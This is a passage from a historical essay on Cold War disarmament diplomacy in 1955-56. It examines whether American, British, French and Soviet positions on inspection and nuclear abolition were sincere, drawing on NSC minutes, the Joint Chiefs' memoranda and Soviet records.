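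The Council then decided what the American delegates should say in London two weeks later. Under Action 1328, they were to keep supporting the current American positions, with some change of emphasis to allow for accumulated stockpiles, and to avoid any position that would "materially prejudice" later proposals. Lodge said the delegation would not have to reveal its intentions and expected the meeting to be largely a cold war exercise. George Humphrey, the treasury secretary, was glad, because the departments could not agree on a firm position in time. He thought the United States should simply avoid freezing its position.

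The American positions had been privately provisional since February, before the London session began, and the September reservation made this public. This weakens Noel-Baker's case in one way, because the United States did not suddenly abandon a firm commitment when the Soviet Union agreed. But it also strengthens his case, because Lloyd had told the Commons that Britain would write its proposals into a treaty, while the Americans were keeping theirs on the table mainly until they had thought of something else.

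### Stassen's first report

Stassen, chosen for the role the Council had decided on 10 February to fill, presented his first report on 26 May, sixteen days after the Soviet proposal. According to Condit's official history, *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy 1955-1956* (1998), he suggested that the Soviet move was either propaganda or a serious wish to negotiate, and did not try to decide between the two. Either way, he thought the proposal unacceptable in its initial form because its control procedures were grossly inadequate. That judgement is fair on access and the veto. But negotiators can change an initial proposal, and surely the most important thing to find out was whether the Soviet government was serious.

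The Council seems to have had little interest in the question. In the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 250th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955), the discussion after Stassen's presentation is about his plan, and nobody mentions the 10 May proposal.

Stassen wanted to freeze armaments at existing levels. The parties would disclose all their weapons and stop making and testing nuclear ones, under a commission with unrestricted rights of inspection. He assumed that nobody could verify total nuclear disarmament, because nobody could find every existing nuclear weapon, and that the Soviet Union would become able to destroy the United States if the arms race went on. A freeze would slow the Soviet build-up without requiring inspectors to find every existing weapon.

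His first recommendation was that American policy "should no longer propose the elimination of nuclear weapons". Eisenhower agreed that a ban offered little chance of removing the danger, and asked for more attention to controlling bombers, submarines and intercontinental missiles. He thought a control commission should be able to inspect the means of delivery as well as the places where states made and stored nuclear devices.

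When Vice President Richard Nixon asked about Communist China, Stassen said it could stay outside the first phase. He said the United States would keep its great nuclear capability for those five or ten years, so it would not worry much if Moscow smuggled a few bombs to the Chinese. This was the Oppenheimer panel's reasoning, and Stassen put it to the president while the Subcommittee was in recess.

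Doubt about hidden stocks led officials to look for a treaty they could verify, as one would expect if they wanted a treaty. A government using verification as an excuse would have had no need to do this in a top secret meeting. But a freeze also suited the United States, which was far ahead, so Stassen's plan does not show that verification was the Americans' only concern.

### The argument over a freeze

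The Joint Chiefs opposed even the freeze. In a memorandum of 16 June they told Wilson that they preferred a comprehensive programme, to follow or accompany a settlement of "other vital international problems". They thought Stassen exaggerated how well his plan would protect against surprise attack. They doubted that the Soviet Union would accept permanent military inferiority, and they complained that West Germany and Japan would not have finished their planned rearmament by 1957. They also feared that world opinion would make it hard for the United States to leave the agreement, even after serious Soviet violations.

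Most of this has nothing to do with finding weapons. A detector would have given better warning of an attack, but it could not have armed West Germany or settled the cold war. It would have eased the fear of world opinion without removing it, since proof of a violation would have made it easier to leave an agreement.

The demand for a political settlement is also a good test of the Chiefs' sincerity, because they had said in 1954 what would count as progress, and the Soviet Union had since done part of it. On 15 May 1955 it signed the treaty that ended the occupation of Austria, which Loper had named in January as one of the signs that would reveal Soviet intentions. Nothing in Condit's summary of the June memoranda suggests that the treaty softened the Chiefs' view. The treaty was only a small part of their list, and the satellite states were no freer than before. Still, the Chiefs had said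 that some of the items would be enough, without ever saying how many.

Stassen submitted a revised plan on 23 June. He added limits on conventional weapons production, foreign bases and troops abroad, and set levels to which Germany and Japan could build. The Defense Department still preferred a continued arms race to any disarmament agreement likely to be reached. But the State Department objected because it wanted some actual reductions in the first phase and some hope of eventually eliminating nuclear weapons. Both departments asked for features that would make the plan more attractive to Moscow. Since the Defense Department did not want an agreement, it may have been thinking of how the offer would look.

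The Chiefs repeated their objections on 27 June, now emphasizing "the given condition of Soviet bad faith". Wilson endorsed their views in a memorandum to Eisenhower the next day. An aide noted by hand that the president knew its contents by 29 June, according to the source notes in the State Department's *Review of Basic Disarmament Policy*. That day Dulles was circulating his own draft and wanted comments by 3 p.m.

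The Council met on 30 June, and Eisenhower and Dulles disagreed with the Chiefs. According to Condit, Eisenhower thought the freeze could serve as a basis for negotiation and would show whether the Soviet position on inspection had really changed. Dulles said the United States would lose allies and overseas bases if it made no progress. He believed that internal difficulties were making the Soviet leaders want some arms reduction, and that Stassen's plan would meet that wish while freezing American atomic superiority. Wilson said he was not impressed by how inspection had worked in Korea, where a neutral commission was supposed to supervise the armistice. Radford added that effective inspection would mean "vast policing and spying systems on both sides".

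In this remark, Radford objected to inspection itself, even inspection that works. A machine that revealed only weapons would have resolved this objection, but few of the other points he raised.

Eisenhower told Stassen to study inspection further and come back with an acceptable system, without choosing between his advisers. The Council's Action 1419 of that day committed the United States to "actively seek" an international system for the "regulation and reduction of armed forces and armaments", though nobody had agreed on what the system would contain. Stassen later quoted this wording in a report that the Council's secretary, Lay, circulated in *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*.

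When Stassen told Striganov in September that the United States needed to study what inspection could do, he was telling the truth, because the president had ordered the study. He did not say that Eisenhower's advisers disagreed about whether the United States should want an agreement, and that a study was something they could all accept for the time being. The American government reserved its old positions because it no longer believed in the nuclear part of them and had not agreed on replacements. This was partly because of doubts about verification and partly because the Defense Department opposed any likely agreement, which Stassen did not mention to the Soviet diplomats.

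### What the inspectors were for

Eisenhower announced Open Skies in Geneva on 21 July. Eight days later Wilson asked the Joint Chiefs how to carry it out, a task they had not sought. He told them to consider both protecting the United States against surprise attack and the possibility of gaining other information "of great intelligence value". The second aim would have confirmed Soviet suspicions about inspection. It does not make the first insincere, but it gave the Defense Department a reason to want wider access than a treaty needed.

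The Chiefs delivered a detailed plan on 19 October. It would begin with a trial in which each country opened a few of its own bases and units, including one bomber base, one submarine base and one army division. If the trial worked, the two sides would exchange and check information about their combat units, then their installations and nuclear storage sites. The final stage would cover armed forces throughout both countries. The Chiefs estimated that ground inspection in that stage would require 35,738 military personnel, about half of them from the Air Force, and that aerial inspection would require four Air Force wings and four Navy squadrons.

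Even this enormous force would not have looked for hidden bombs. The Chiefs excluded nuclear installations from the early inspections, and ground observers would have checked only the outside of the nuclear storage sites. In the comprehensive stage they would have followed the movement of weapons from storage to combat units. The plan could have warned of an attack in preparation, but it could not have shown whether the Soviet declaration was complete. The Perkins panel of 1961 thought that about 450 technical staff could police a cut-off. The two systems had different purposes, and the number of inspectors depended largely on which danger officials had chosen to worry about.

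On the evidence, the Chiefs' number was large because military planners had been told to watch a very large country with no limit on staff, not because the Chiefs wanted Moscow to refuse. Soon after sending the plan off, the Chiefs began to worry that others would think it excessive. Radford asked a retired admiral, Leslie Stevens, for a report, and Stevens criticised the estimate. Officials who wanted a refusal would have had little reason to worry about this or to ask for a report.

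On 11 October Eisenhower wrote to Bulganin that he would agree to inspection teams at key points on each side's territory, which the Soviet Union had proposed on 10 May. American officials were willing to accept a Soviet proposal when it helped against the danger they now cared about most.

### "Various excuses"

On 30 December 1955 Stassen dined alone with Dulles. In *Memorandum of a Conversation*, Dulles (1955) recorded Stassen saying that his group had become convinced that "any substantial disarmament" would not really be in the interest of the United States. Stassen said the best goal was to stabilise arms at about the present level, and that going lower would be dangerous because the Soviet Union could reverse course and rearm more quickly.

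Dulles replied that "if this were in fact our position", they would have to think hard about how to present it in public. He said the government could not "go on" for much longer "pretending" to favour arms cuts while it found "various excuses" for putting off a decision.

Dulles's remark is limited evidence that the verification doubts were a pretext. He was talking about arms reduction in general, and he did not say which excuses he meant or mention verification or hidden nuclear stocks. He was also telling Stassen what would follow if the government really had adopted the view of Stassen's group. His discomfort suggests that he did not share that view, or at least did not want to defend it.

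The phrase "go on" pretending still implies that the pretence had already begun. Dulles did not argue that the United States had been sincere all along, nor did he ask Stassen whether better inspection would change the group's mind. By the end of the year Stassen, the official in charge of disarmament, opposed substantial cuts because of how fast the Soviet Union could rearm. Verification could only partly address that concern. Perfect inspection would have helped by detecting rearmament as soon as it began, but the United States would still have lost the race if Soviet factories and call-ups were faster.

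This is the best private evidence for Noel-Baker's charge, and it applies much more to the force ceilings of 1 to 1.5 million men than to the nuclear ban. Stassen's group now wanted to keep existing force levels, which were far above those ceilings.

### Thirty thousand inspectors

Four weeks later Stassen asked the Council to approve his full plan. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 274th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1956) contains the frankest exchange on inspection in the series. Stassen wanted an inspection force of thirty to forty thousand people. The United States would cut its forces from 2.8 million to 2.5 million during the first year if the Soviet Union accepted aerial inspection and made modest cuts of its own. After perhaps two years, both would reserve all new nuclear production for peaceful purposes. Under his plan, the United States would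 not eliminate existing nuclear weapons or stop testing them, and it would make no drastic cut in its forces for about five years.

The figure of 2.5 million was therefore a modest first step from existing strength, never a revised estimate of what inspectors could verify. The United States publicly proposed it as a ceiling that year. The refusal to stop tests was also new. In May Stassen had included an end to testing in his freeze, but he had since removed it, although it was one of the easiest measures to check.

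Dulles attacked the plan, predicting that the Soviet Union would "never, never agree" to inspection on this scale. If Stassen was right that nothing less would do, he said, they were seeking something they could never have. He complained that the Council had never seen an adequate study of a lighter system, or of deeper reductions. Nobody could find the nuclear weapons that the Soviet Union might have hidden, he said, but inspectors could check long-range bombers and missiles, and as few as a thousand inspectors in the Soviet Union might be enough to prevent a surprise attack. Noel-Baker made much the same argument two years later.

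Stassen answered that his task groups had considered all these points thoroughly. Both he and Dulles could be right, because his staff could have rejected lighter inspection without sending the Council a study of it. But the Council had treated inspection as the central obstacle for almost a year, and Dulles did not think it had examined the most obvious way around it. Wilson also thought that far fewer inspectors might be enough if they could move freely. If the government had seen verification as its only obstacle, it would probably have asked for that study early. Its failure to do so is consistent with a government that was preoccupied with surprise attack and in no hurry to disarm.

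Dulles also weakened the argument that inspection problems could not justify the higher ceilings of 1956. He called ground forces "precisely the most difficult field" because a totalitarian state could expand them quickly and quietly. Eisenhower disagreed at the same meeting, and expected aerial inspection to work quite well on ground forces. Dulles worried mostly about how fast the Soviet Union could call men up again. That is a reasonable objection to low ceilings, but it was just as reasonable in March 1955, when the Western governments proposed them.

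Other advisers were less concerned with inspection. Humphrey called the nuclear capability "our one great advantage" and would not limit it while Soviet conventional forces had no limit. Wilson thought his colleagues exaggerated the importance of inspection and should decide what to do if the Soviet Union broke an agreement. Radford said that the Soviet leaders had no intention of keeping any agreement they could profitably escape. He added that once the United States made such an offer, pressure from its allies would prevent it from withdrawing. Stassen had reserved every American position four months earlier, but Radford still worried about being held to an offer.

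Dulles agreed with the Chiefs that a real agreement with the Soviet Union was unlikely. He thought disarmament proposals were "probably an operation in public relations", and that the United States must seem to strive for disarmament or lose its allies. Stassen replied that the best propaganda would be proposals the government was genuinely prepared to carry out.

Eisenhower refused to approve the plan, even conditionally, and asked for a draft speech to test allied and Soviet opinion. He also gave the strongest statement of why he wanted disarmament, saying that the United States was piling up weapons it knew would never make it safe because it did not know what else to do. He thought the size of the inspection force alone would never decide whether Moscow accepted, and he hoped that small steps might create some confidence. He also said he could have written the Joint Chiefs' objections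 himself.

### Dulles and Stassen

The title of David Tal's 2006 article on the quarrel between Dulles and Stassen, *The Secretary of State versus the Secretary of Peace*, suggests a clearer split over disarmament than the documents of 1955 and early 1956 support. Stassen, the special assistant whom newspapers nicknamed the "Secretary of Peace", wanted an agreement more than Dulles did, and wanted it sooner, but his agreement would have kept arms at about their existing level under a very large inspection system. Dulles had much less faith in any agreement and thought the public would expect deeper cuts with lighter inspection.

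Dulles and Stassen disagreed partly about which audience mattered. Dulles feared that allies who might refuse to let the United States use nuclear weapons from their territory would see Stassen's plan as insincere. Stassen believed he could win world support for it. *The Illusion of Progress, 1956*, a book chapter on this period, reports that Stassen called his January package a compromise, while Dulles and the Joint Chiefs complained that they could find no evidence of compromise in it. Dulles, however, wanted the plan to go further, and the Chiefs thought it already went too far.

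A personal quarrel between Dulles and Stassen explains little of what happened in 1955. On 30 June Dulles and Eisenhower defended Stassen's freeze against the Defense Department, and in September the State Department let Stassen place a reservation on earlier American positions. The deeper division was between officials who thought some agreement might make the country safer and those who thought none on offer would. Dulles moved between the two groups, depending on whether he was thinking about the allies or the Soviet government.

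### Was the United States in Deadlock?

Evangelista concludes that the doubts were a pretext in 1955. The Defense Department's position fits his reading almost exactly, since in June 1955 it preferred the continuing arms race to any agreement it thought likely. The position of Stassen's group fits on substantial reductions, and Humphrey's fits on nuclear limits alone.

The Defense Department preferred the arms race to the agreements it thought likely, which it expected to be poorly enforced. That does not quite show that it also preferred the arms race to a verified treaty. Defense Secretary Wilson also told the National Security Council in January 1956 that he and the Chiefs agreed that American security would worsen if nothing was done. This is hard to reconcile with the view that they were content with the arms race, although the Chiefs always wanted a political settlement before the remedies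 they proposed.

Eisenhower's doubts are harder to dismiss as a pretext. He said that he would accept verified nuclear abolition on more generous terms than the Western governments were offering, and he had a strategic reason to want it. He faced a Prisoner's Dilemma, and he thought reliable inspection was impossible. Because he made the final decision, a perfect detector might have led the American government to support a nuclear ban over the Joint Chiefs' objections. But he had not overruled them on a freeze, which was a much smaller step. By January 1956 Dulles was also insisting that the United States must remain able to use atomic weapons against a non-nuclear Soviet attack, a need that a detector would not have removed.

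Whether the United States was in Deadlock also depends on the treaty. It came close on the low force ceilings, where Stassen, the Chiefs and the Defense Department all opposed deep cuts. The president was willing to accept nuclear abolition, but the military was not. Most of the civilians favoured a freeze or a cut-off, partly because the United States was ahead. The Soviet Union may have been the reluctant party there, since it had no obvious reason to agree to stay behind. The Chiefs had raised this objection to Stassen's plan.

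The table gives the likely effect of a detector that revealed every weapon on both sides. The judgements in the last column are inferences, and those for Strauss and Wilson rest on only a few remarks.

| Official | Main reasons given in private, 1954-1956 | Would perfect verification have changed his position? |
|---|---|---|
| Eisenhower | No foolproof system was possible; the United States could be destroyed by the new weapons | Yes on a nuclear ban; unclear on deep troop cuts |
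| Dulles | Soviet bad faith; the need to hold allies; the need to be able to use atomic weapons first | Probably not on a nuclear ban; he already wanted to explore limits on bombers and missiles with lighter inspection |
| Stassen | Nobody could find hidden stocks; fear of surprise attack; the Soviet Union could rearm faster | It would have made his freeze easier to accept; probably not enough for deep cuts |
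| Wilson | Political causes of war; cheating; no plan for responding to violations | Partly, but he also wanted political progress and a way to answer violations |
| Radford and the Joint Chiefs | Soviet bad faith; unsettled political disputes; German and Japanese rearmament; loss of American superiority | Probably not |
| Strauss | Nobody could be sure that all nuclear weapons were gone | Possibly; his own plan allowed nuclear limits after inspectors had checked the disclosures |
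| Humphrey | Nuclear weapons offset the Soviet army | Not unless the treaty also limited Soviet conventional forces |

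## What Britain, France and the Soviet Union wanted from the talks

Noel-Baker's charge that American reluctance prevented a treaty in 1955 holds only if Britain and France were serious about the plan they had put forward, and the Soviet Union about its 10 May proposal. Neither can be taken for granted. The Foreign Office saw the spring offer partly as a way to find out whether the Soviet government was bluffing. France was taking its first steps towards building its own bomb, and the Soviet leaders had reasons to make their proposal even if they expected a refusal.

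### Britain's test of sincerity

The Foreign Office's tactical plan for the London session dates from 31 January 1955. Letters between the Foreign Office and the British delegation at the United Nations ten days later show that officials saw the session as a test of Soviet sincerity. Writers who had not seen these files assumed that the West made its concessions that spring in order to reach agreement.

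A government that tests the other side may still want a treaty, depending on what it plans to do if the other side passes. On 10 May the Soviet Union met the test on force ceilings and timing but not on access. Britain then voted to adjourn, and nothing it did over the summer suggests that ministers had decided how to respond to a partial success.

In *Soviet Interests in Arms Control and Disarmament*, the main volume of the MIT study, Bloomfield, Clemens and Griffiths (1965) judged that a limit of 650,000 men would have meant little sacrifice for Britain or France. In April 1957 Britain announced, without a treaty, that it would go well below that limit, cutting its forces from 690,000 to 375,000 by the end of 1962.

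Britain had more to lose from a nuclear ban. The cabinet decided in July 1954 to build a hydrogen bomb, a month after Britain and France put forward their plan to abolish such weapons. It announced the decision in February 1955, a week after the correspondence about testing Soviet sincerity. Churchill defended the decision in the speech of 1 March that Noel-Baker liked to quote.

Britain may have started work on a hydrogen bomb in 1954 as insurance, though doing so while negotiating on disarmament makes it look as if it was bluffing. It did not test one until 1957, so it could have stopped if the talks had produced a treaty. It also had more to fear from these weapons than either superpower. A secret committee under William Strath, a senior civil servant, estimated in March 1955 that ten hydrogen bombs could kill about 12 million people in Britain. A minister who had read that report might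 well have wanted both a ban and strong assurance that the Soviet Union was keeping it.

British officials thought the new Soviet friendliness was at least partly genuine. *British Attitudes towards the Soviet Union, 1951-1956* (Swann, 1994) finds that by 1956 they attributed the change to West German rearmament, the cost of arms and of supporting allies, and above all the hydrogen bomb. After the Geneva summit, Eden and Macmillan were convinced there would be no war. By the end of the year the Foreign Office had concluded that the Soviet Union still wanted global supremacy but would now pursue it mainly through trade and aid.

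Macmillan was therefore not expecting a Soviet attack when he told Warbey in November that Moscow had never accepted control. His complaint may still have been accurate, but if ministers thought fear of the hydrogen bomb was already keeping the peace, they had less reason to take risks for a disarmament treaty.

### The German army that did not yet exist

On 20 January 1955 a cabinet committee of officials considered a paper on how German rearmament related to general disarmament. The two policies were hard to reconcile because the West was about to ask West Germany to raise 500,000 men while asking everyone else to reduce their armies. Opponents of German rearmament could fairly ask why it should not wait for the outcome of the disarmament talks. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, supporters of West German membership of NATO had already put off a summit with the Soviet Union until the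 allied parliaments had ratified that membership in the spring.

This gave the Western governments a reason unrelated to inspection to avoid long negotiations in the summer of 1955. They might have accepted a treaty that allowed for the new German army. But they could also expect the Soviet Union to draw out the talks to delay that army, in which case even a Soviet concession on access for inspectors would have been unwelcome.

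Just before the summit, Italy's foreign minister, Gaetano Martino, told his NATO colleagues that the West could not agree to American and British troops leaving the continent if Soviet troops merely withdrew behind their own border, as NATO's *Summary Reports of the North Atlantic Council* (1955) record. Even perfect detection would not have met this objection, because it concerned how far each side's troops would withdraw.

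### Moch and his government

Jules Moch had opposed German rearmament since 1950, when he was France's defence minister, and in 1954 he led the parliamentary opposition to a European army that would have included German units. He therefore had a personal reason to want general disarmament to succeed. He consistently held that neither disarmament nor control should happen without the other, and that disarmament should proceed step by step, as far as inspectors could currently check it.

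Like the Oppenheimer panel's advice, his formula would have let the parties go ahead with the earlier cuts even if nobody could account for the last bombs. He is the strongest example of a Western delegate whose doubts about verification limited the cuts he would accept but did not lead him to refuse an agreement.

In December 1954 the French prime minister, Pierre Mendès France, held a meeting on whether to make an atomic bomb, and historians still disagree about whether he made the decision there. In May 1955, days after the Subcommittee adjourned, ministers in the next government secretly agreed to fund more plutonium production. France had no nuclear weapons, so full abolition would have made it the equal of Britain and the United States, while a treaty that only stopped production would have left it permanently behind them. France therefore had a real interest in the complete plan, at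 least until it had its own bomb. That interest makes Moch's offer more credible, but it also made his government unlikely to accept the partial treaties that were easiest to verify.

Antoine Pinay, the foreign minister, showed the government's priorities at the same NATO meeting. He promised to defend the alliance and the agreements on West Germany and to oppose German neutrality. He also said Europe could have no security while the two sides' forces were so unequal, which was an argument for deep Soviet troop cuts. Yet his opening statement did not mention the Soviet offer of such cuts, which Moch had called historic two months earlier.

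Dulles spoke for all three Western powers on disarmament. He called the 10 May proposal an advance but questioned its sincerity, because its political conditions might let the Soviet Union put off the useful parts indefinitely. He also said that effective control would mean admitting foreigners to Western factories and that some industrial processes might become common knowledge, a difficulty Western ministers seldom mentioned in public. He asked the allies whether they were ready to give Soviet inspectors the same access they were demanding for their own inspectors. NATO's summary has no answer from Pinay or Macmillan, who spoke next.

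Inspection in Western Europe later met resistance from within the alliance. According to David Tal's *From the Open Skies proposal of 1955 to the Norstad Plan 1960*, Eisenhower's aerial inspection proposal led to a 1960 plan named after General Lauris Norstad, NATO's supreme commander, and West Germany and France ended it. Charles de Gaulle governed France by then, so this is weak evidence of what Moch's colleagues thought in 1955, but it shows that a Western government could itself find inspection unwelcome.

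At the Geneva summit, Britain and France were still closer to the spring offer than the United States was. The Soviet delegation wanted the leaders' joint instructions to their foreign ministers to mention a ban on the bomb. The Americans wanted to leave it out, but the British and French said they were in no position to oppose it. Dulles reported this in the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 256th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955), and added that his delegation had kept the ban out without the public noticing. The allies may have believed in the ban, or they may only have thought they could not disown it so soon after proposing it.

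In 1956 the Western governments raised the British and French force ceilings from 650,000 to 750,000 men each, and raised the American ceiling too. France was by then sending large numbers of conscripts to Algeria, where a war of independence had begun in November 1954. The British and French increases were much smaller than the American one, but the difficulty of detecting hidden plutonium doesn't explain them any better.

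### Were the two sides ever close?

Historians who have compared the British and American files argue that East and West never came close to a settlement, because the West, at least, was hesitant to commit to any real disarmament. They reject the common view that 1954-1955 was the best opportunity for disarmament in the Cold War.

Noel-Baker also thought the West hesitated, but only once agreement came within reach. According to the newer account, officials had never intended to carry out the reductions they were proposing. On that reading, the September reservation looks less like a betrayal of the spring offer than a belated admission that the offer had not been sincere.

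Macmillan also denied that agreement had been close, but he blamed Soviet resistance to control. If the West was hesitant about disarmament itself, a Soviet concession on control would not have been enough to secure agreement. The newer account therefore weakens the official defence more than Noel-Baker's case.

Whether a treaty was possible depends partly on what counts as disarmament. These historians mean the reduction or abolition of weapons, which leaves out limits on testing, production or deployment and measures against surprise attack. Two governments might have been far apart on abolishing their arsenals but fairly close on posting observers at each other's ports and airfields. Eisenhower accepted the idea of such observers in the autumn of 1955. There is good evidence that no treaty on the scale of the Anglo-French plan was possible, but it does not rule out a smaller one.

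Some of the apparent closeness between the Soviet and Western positions was only diplomatic. The United Nations' *First Committee, 699th Meeting* (1954) records that on 25 October 1954 a Canadian draft resolution had all five members of the Subcommittee as sponsors. One speaker cited this as proof that the two sides had moved closer, and complained that other delegates were trying to deny it. But the five had agreed only to continue talking, not to give up any weapons.

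### Why the Soviet Union might have meant it

The best evidence of what the Soviet Union wanted is how far it cut its army. The Soviet government announced a cut of 640,000 men in August 1955 and a further 1.2 million in May 1956. By Khrushchev's later figures, its forces fell by more than two million men between 1955 and 1958, without a treaty. That was about half the reduction that the Western ceiling would have required.

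The Supreme Soviet of the U.S.S.R. (1956), the country's parliament, called the reductions an act of good will. Bloomfield and colleagues instead argue that the government wanted to spend the savings on new weapons and expected a labour shortage as the small wartime generation reached working age. These motives make the troop offer more believable, because a state that wants a smaller army anyway has less reason to cheat on a treaty that requires one. But the Soviet government made the cuts without admitting any inspectors, so they don't show how much access it would have granted.

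Vojtech Mastny, a historian of Soviet foreign policy, argues in *The Cambridge History of the Cold War* that Khrushchev's interest in disarmament was genuine. He thinks Khrushchev believed the Soviet Union could safely rely less on military power and would benefit if the Cold War became less military.

The Soviet government also made a real concession by leaving Austria, which was one of the tests that American officials had set. On 12 July 1955, six days before the summit, Khrushchev told the party's Central Committee why he had wanted to leave (Khrushchev 1955, *Central Committee Plenum of the CPSU Ninth Session, Concluding Word*). He had asked the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, whether he was for or against war. When Molotov said he was against it, Khrushchev asked what Soviet troops were doing in Vienna.

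In the same speech Khrushchev helped explain why the Soviet position wavered in the spring. The Presidium, the party's ruling body, had told Molotov to send new instructions on arms control to Yakov Malik, the ambassador in London who was negotiating in the Subcommittee. Molotov sent different ones. When his colleagues challenged him, he blamed a mistake in the coded telegram, and they gave him a warning. In 1965 Bloomfield and colleagues had guessed from published sources that Khrushchev was overcoming Molotov's resistance in those months. They also noticed that two Soviet newspapers were still defending the old hard line in mid-March, after Gromyko had abandoned it. Soviet leaders would hardly have needed to quarrel in private over their instructions if they were negotiating only for show, although they may have been quarrelling about how best to do that.

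### Why it might have been a bid for the initiative

Khrushchev explained the new arms policy in terms of appearances. He asked who would ever agree to the old Soviet proposal that everyone cut by a third. That proposal, he said, let the West present the Soviet Union as an enemy of disarmament. The Presidium had therefore decided to propose levels suited to each country's size and population, to "knock all of the trumps out of the hands of the imperialists" and take the initiative. He did not name the 10 May proposal, but he was describing the change the Soviet delegation made that spring.

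These remarks count against the view that the proposal was purely a peace offer. But Khrushchev was attacking Molotov in front of party officials, and he had a reason to present every concession as a blow against capitalism. He defended the Austrian treaty in similar terms, and that treaty was a real concession. He also complained that nobody could accept the old proposal, which would matter to a leader whether he wanted an agreement or only wanted to look reasonable.

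West German rearmament gave Moscow another motive. Vyshinsky's speech accepting the Anglo-French plan came while Western ministers were meeting in London to bring West Germany into NATO. Khrushchev told the Central Committee that an earlier settlement in Austria might have changed the fate of the resulting agreements, and someone in the hall said they would never have come about. By 10 May 1955 Moscow could no longer keep West Germany out of the alliance, but it could still slow the growth of the West German army, which had no soldiers yet. The limit on smaller powers that Bulganin proposed at the summit would have kept that army to less than half its planned size.

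Dulles came to doubt that the Soviet Union feared German military power. He told the National Security Council on 28 July that the Western delegations had offered reassurance about it and got no response. He concluded that the Soviet leaders were more worried about losing East Germany and unsettling their other satellites. If he was right, the Soviet Union had less to gain from a disarmament treaty than its speeches about German militarism suggested.

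The weapons the Soviet Union was developing are stronger evidence against the sincerity of its full proposal. The 10 May proposal would have abolished nuclear weapons by the end of 1957. The Soviet Union tested its first intercontinental missile in August 1957, and Bloomfield and colleagues think it had given its missile programme priority by about 1955. Employment in Soviet research institutes rose by 23 per cent between July 1955 and December 1956. Abolition would have ended the American lead in bombers, but it would also have removed the warheads from the missiles with which Moscow hoped to overtake the United States. Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that comprehensive disarmament did not serve vital Soviet interests, and that Moscow may have been more serious about limited measures such as control posts.

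### Inspectors in the Soviet Union

The Soviet government had a military reason to keep inspectors out, even if it intended to disarm. In the spring and summer of 1955 its air force repeatedly flew new long-range bombers over Moscow, probably using every aircraft available. On 13 May, three days after the Soviet proposal, the US Defense Department announced that it was revising its estimate of Soviet bomber production. The real force was tiny. Inspectors who could visit any airfield would have discovered this, and Khrushchev admitted in his memoirs that he had not wanted foreigners to see how weak his country was.

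Soviet leaders could keep this kind of secrecy and still want arms control, because a weaker state may want limits on weapons but fear what would happen if its rival learned how weak it was. But the secrecy makes it very unlikely that they would have accepted full Western-style access in 1955. The 10 May proposal did allow posts at airfields, which might have exposed some of the deception, so they either accepted that risk or expected to control what the inspectors saw.

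Eisenhower came closest to testing the Soviet offer on inspection. After he proposed aerial inspection at Geneva, Khrushchev called the idea impractical and mainly propaganda, and asked him to accept the Soviet inspection plan of 10 May. Eisenhower replied that he would accept the Soviet plan if the Soviet Union accepted his. According to Eisenhower's account in the minutes of 28 July, Khrushchev left without answering.

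Khrushchev's refusal of Eisenhower's plan counts against him, but the plan went further than the Western terms of the spring, which had not included aerial photography of the whole country. The Soviet Union objected that Eisenhower was offering inspection without disarmament. It would also have learned less from the plan than the Americans, since Western countries were already fairly open and the plan left out American bases abroad. Bloomfield and colleagues infer that Moscow would not accept more inspection than the planned disarmament required. Molotov said in October that aerial photography might be considered in the final stage of a full programme, and in November 1956 the Soviet Union offered it for the area within 800 kilometres on either side of the line between the alliances in Europe.

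The Soviet Union also made concessions on ground inspection. In March 1956 it proposed cuts in conventional forces alone. The control organ would start work a month before the first reductions, and its inspectors would have access to military units, arms depots, bases and the factories that made conventional weapons. For everything except nuclear weapons, this greatly narrowed two of the disagreements of May 1955, over when inspectors would arrive and what they could see. The proposal did not cover nuclear production, so the problem of secret bombs did not arise. Moscow then hardened its position again, and by August 1957 it was offering weaker inspection terms than it had in 1955 and early 1956.

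In July 1956 Gromyko accepted the new Western ceilings of 2.5 million and 750,000 as a first step, provided that the old, lower ceilings followed. He tied this to a wider programme that included a ban on nuclear weapons, so his acceptance again came with terms the West was bound to resist.

If the 10 May proposal had been only propaganda, Moscow should have publicised the September reservation widely. Soviet diplomats complained sharply in the talks, and in February 1956 Khrushchev accused the West of going back on its word. But the Soviet press aimed at foreign readers hardly mentioned the reservation in 1955. The N.Z. Press Association's *The West And Soviet To Take New Look At Arms Control* reports that on the eve of the New York session, three days after Stassen told Striganov about the reservation, Moscow radio said only that Moscow expected concessions from the West and would consider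 Western proposals seriously. Bloomfield and colleagues think the Soviet leaders were holding back to avoid weakening the Western politicians who favoured better relations. That suggests they valued the thaw more than an easy propaganda victory, although they may have wanted the thaw mainly to loosen the Western alliance.

The Soviet Union probably wanted calmer relations, a smaller army and some protection against surprise attack, and would have signed a treaty that gave it these without opening the whole country. It is much less likely that Moscow would have carried out the 10 May proposal in full. As Bloomfield and colleagues point out, the West never explored the proposal, so nobody can say how far it would have gone.

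### What an untested offer can prove

Whether the Soviet proposal was sincere does not settle whether Western doubts were genuine. If a document found in Moscow proved that the proposal was a bluff, that would not show the doubts were genuine, because Western governments did not have the document in 1955 and may have refused for reasons of their own. They may also have honestly misjudged a sincere proposal.

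Their failure to test the offer is better evidence. Suppose a government would gain $V$ from a verified treaty and thinks there is a probability $p$ that the Soviet Union would concede enough access if pressed. If the Soviet Union refuses in public, the government gains a propaganda victory worth $E$. Pressing has a cost $c$. It should press if

$$pV + (1-p)E > c$$

With $V = 10$, $E = 3$ and $p = 0.1$, pressing is worth 3.7 before subtracting any drawbacks, so even a government that thought the offer was almost certainly a bluff would have good reason to press. If the government does not want the treaty, $V$ is negative. With $V = -10$, $p = 0.5$ and $E$ still 3, pressing is worth $-3.5$, because the Soviet Union might say yes.

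The numbers are invented, but American and British officials cared a great deal about public opinion, so $E$ was not small. Their decision not to press therefore suggests either that they did not want the treaty or that pressing had serious drawbacks. It may well have had them, since long talks could have delayed the German army, and a demand for full access would have obliged the West to admit Soviet inspectors to its own factories. Neither drawback shows that the doubt about hidden stocks was insincere, but both would have been reasons to avoid the question even if the plutonium accounts had been perfect.

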